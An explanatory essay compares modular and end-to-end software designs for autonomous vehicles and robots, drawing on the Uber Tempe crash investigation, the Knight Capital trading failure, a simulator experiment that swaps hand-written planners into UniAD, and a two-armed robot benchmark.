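The software labelled the woman a vehicle, then at various times an unknown object and a bicyclist. It used these labels to predict her path, generally predicting that a vehicle in a traffic lane would follow the lane and treating an unknown object as stationary. Her earlier positions would have shown that she was crossing, but the software stopped using an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed. It tracked her until the crash but never predicted her path correctly.

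The system detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they had programmed it to hold off emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the driver took over. After that second, it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

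Three kinds of sensor gave the car redundancy in detecting objects, but all of them fed the same tracking software, so one bad rule there could make all three ineffective. Uber had also turned off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking during tests, which the NTSB said removed a layer of protection. The remaining safeguard was the human driver, who was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB concluded that she would probably have had time to react if she had been watching the road. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its drivers.

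The modular design made this failure easier to explain but didn't make it mild. Investigators could read the labels and predicted paths in the log and identify the rules that had caused the failure. Uber then changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions after its label changed, and to brake hard even when braking could only make a crash less severe. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that, by its own estimate, the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. If the system had been a single network, engineers would have had to retrain it and then check that the change hadn't made it worse in other situations.

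Hand-written software can also fail badly. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a US trading firm, started using new software that its staff had installed on only seven of eight servers. On the eighth, incoming orders activated disused code. That code should have stopped once it had filled a customer's order, but an earlier change had disconnected the part that kept count, so it went on buying and selling. In about 45 minutes the firm made millions of unwanted trades, which cost it more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that no automatic control enforced the size limit on the account holding the unwanted shares.

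Each step in Knight Capital's old code was a readable rule, but the rules together did not limit the loss. A guard that stopped trading at a fixed total would have limited it, whether people had written the trading program or a computer had learned it.

### What the parts don't pass on

The Tempe crash also shows why many engineers prefer end-to-end training. Uber's software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", but a woman pushing a bicycle has features of both a pedestrian and a bicyclist. A network trained end to end doesn't have to choose one label before it plans. It can pass on everything that helped to predict a good driver's action, including the direction she was walking.

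Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, argues that a detector usually passes on only a box and a label, leaving out context that later parts could use. A box labelled "pedestrian" doesn't show whether the person is looking at the traffic or at a phone. The paper is a single-author review and doesn't measure how much this lost information matters.

Another objection to modular systems is that nobody can write rules for every situation. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes the NTSB as saying that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". According to the agency's full report, however, the software could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk, but only from the person's motion and only if it kept labelling them as a pedestrian.

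In Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's calculation, an accident that no part is meant to prevent falls into the term they assume is close to zero. That term includes burst tyres, but also any danger the designers didn't think of. Engineers have no list of such dangers to test for, so they can't estimate the term by testing the parts.

End-to-end training has an advantage when the data include a situation that no engineer anticipated. For example, recordings of city driving contain many people crossing in the middle of the road. If a situation is missing from both the rules and the data, neither design offers a guarantee. The rules at least include a default that an engineer can look up in advance, such as treating an unknown object as stationary, although that default was wrong in the Tempe crash.

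### Hand-written planners on a learned model's perception

Comparing whole cars makes it hard to tell which part of the design causes a difference. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) therefore changes only the planner. It uses UniAD, an end-to-end driving model from 2023 whose other parts detect objects, forecast their movements and mark where the car can drive. It keeps those parts and replaces the learned planner with each of 16 hand-written ones in turn. The best hand-written planner searches for a path around stationary obstacles, then adjusts speed and steering to stay clear of the places where UniAD expects moving cars to be.

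Look tested the hand-written planners and UniAD's own planner in 436 scenarios in HUGSIM, a simulator that creates realistic camera pictures from recordings of real drives and adds other cars. The score, out of 100, combines how much of the route the car completed with penalties for collisions, near misses, leaving the road and uncomfortable driving. UniAD's own planner scored 32.0. Nine of the hand-written planners scored higher, up to 41.8, and seven scored lower.

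Picking the best of 16 after the test favours the hand-written side, but another planner scored 41.0, and Look had not tuned any of them on this simulator. The best one's results depended on what the added car did.

| Added car | UniAD's learned planner | Best hand-written planner | Difference (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 26.6 | 45.4 | +18.8 ± 4.2 |
| Oncoming | 12.5 | 30.3 | +17.8 ± 4.1 |
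| Crossing | 22.0 | 37.1 | +15.1 ± 8.0 |
| Driving in the same direction | 44.0 | 54.9 | +10.8 ± 3.4 |
| Several types | 21.1 | 30.9 | +9.8 ± 5.4 |
| None | 59.3 | 67.4 | +8.1 ± 3.0 |
| Steering at the test car | 13.9 | 12.9 | −1.0 ± 2.8 |

The learned planner hit a stationary car in 31 of 80 scenarios, and the hand-written planner did so in 13. The hand-written planner had no advantage when a car steered at it, because UniAD's forecasts didn't predict the turn and the planner's rules had nothing to react to. In some of these scenarios, the learned planner drove faster and got past before the other car arrived. The hand-written planner also left its route more often in turns, because UniAD often failed to mark the road the planner needed to take.

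The hand-written planners received only UniAD's readable outputs, while the learned planner also used the network's internal numbers, yet the best hand-written planner still drove better overall. This is some evidence against the idea that interfaces lose too much information. In 31 of the 182 runs in which the learned planner hit a car, the hand-written one completed the route with the same perception, so Look attributes those crashes to the planner. In another 131, both hit a car, and he couldn't tell whether perception or planning was at fault.

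UniAD is three years old, and newer learned models may plan better. One of these, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios, higher than every hand-written planner, but it scored lower than the best hand-written planner on the "hard" group (30.6 compared with 34.8). HUGSIM also does not penalize driving in the oncoming lane, which helps a planner that swerves around parked cars.

Look also ran the hand-written planners on nuPlan, a benchmark that gives planners the true positions of other cars and does penalise use of the oncoming lane. In his comparison with published results, a planner combining learning with rules came first in all four tests, and the best hand-written planner came close to the leaders in some.

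These scores mostly measure how often and how early a planner fails. A HUGSIM run ends at the first collision, whether the car scrapes a bumper or hits another car head-on at speed. Look's experiment therefore supports the claim that hand-written planners can crash less, but doesn't show that their crashes are less serious.

### Robots whose motion planner can refuse

*A Diagnostic Benchmark for Embodied Mind, Physical Action, and Mind-Action Composition* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes in more detail how systems fail. Its benchmark, Mind2Act World, has 30 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, such as cooking, folding cloth and carrying loose balls on a tray. Six end-to-end policies turned camera images and an instruction directly into arm movements. Three general-purpose models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, instead chose a position for the gripper, and conventional motion-planning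 software either planned the movement or rejected the request.

The end-to-end policies often carried on after something had gone wrong. The most successful, InternW0, completed 8.7 percent of its attempts. In 271 of 300 attempts at the cooking task, it turned on the heat before all the ingredients were in the pot. In 88 of its 190 failures on a button-pressing task, another policy, G0.5, kept responding to an old light signal after the light had changed.

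GPT-6 Astra completed 34.6 percent of its attempts. It ended 459 of its 589 failed attempts itself, often after the motion planner had rejected the positions it requested. Huang and colleagues don't report how many requests the planner rejected, so we don't know how many of the 459 endings those rejections caused.

If a robot can stop safely, giving up is usually a milder failure than heating a half-filled pot. But a motion planner mainly checks whether the arm can make a movement, not whether the movement is a good idea. GPT-6 Astra knocked dominoes over while placing them in 21 of 30 attempts to set up a chain. It also failed all 30 attempts to carry the balls, each time while lifting the tray.

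Google's Gemini 4 Argon used the same planner but gave up in 829 of 900 attempts and completed 4.7 percent, so the planner doesn't explain GPT-6 Astra's higher success rate either.

Huang and colleagues rank the two groups separately because the conditions differed. The general-purpose models had the motion planner, a command for giving up, and four times as much simulated time. The end-to-end policies had trained on 4,500 demonstrations of these tasks, but every step in those demonstrations succeeded, so the policies never saw how to recover from a failed step. The lack of such examples could by itself explain why the policies carried on after a step failed, without any difference in design.

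The simulator also paused while a model was computing. GPT-6 Astra took 9.2 seconds per request on average in the tasks that tested movement, but the hardest version of the button task allowed only 2.6 seconds to respond. At that speed, the model would have missed the deadline on a real robot. The benchmark shows that a hand-written part can turn some bad actions into refusals, but measuring the part's effect fairly would require running the same model with and without it.

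### Why crash records don't settle the question

Waymo and Tesla have both driven very long distances on public roads, but comparing their crash records doesn't isolate the effect of how they divide up their software. Waymo's driverless cars keep to mapped roads, while Tesla's Full Self-Driving covers a much wider range of roads. Tesla's crash record also depends on both the software and the driver supervising it.

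Comparing Tesla before and after its move to a single network wouldn't isolate the effect of the design either, because the training data and other parts of the system could have changed at the same time. NHTSA's public counts also don't separate the software versions.

Severity is even harder to compare because the worst crashes are the rarest. Kalra and Paddock calculated that showing even a 20 percent difference from the human death rate could take billions of miles of driving.

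A convincing test would put both designs in identical cars, assign them at random to the same roads, give them the same supervision and record how serious each crash was. Look's experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of the design, but it took place in a simulator and didn't measure severity.
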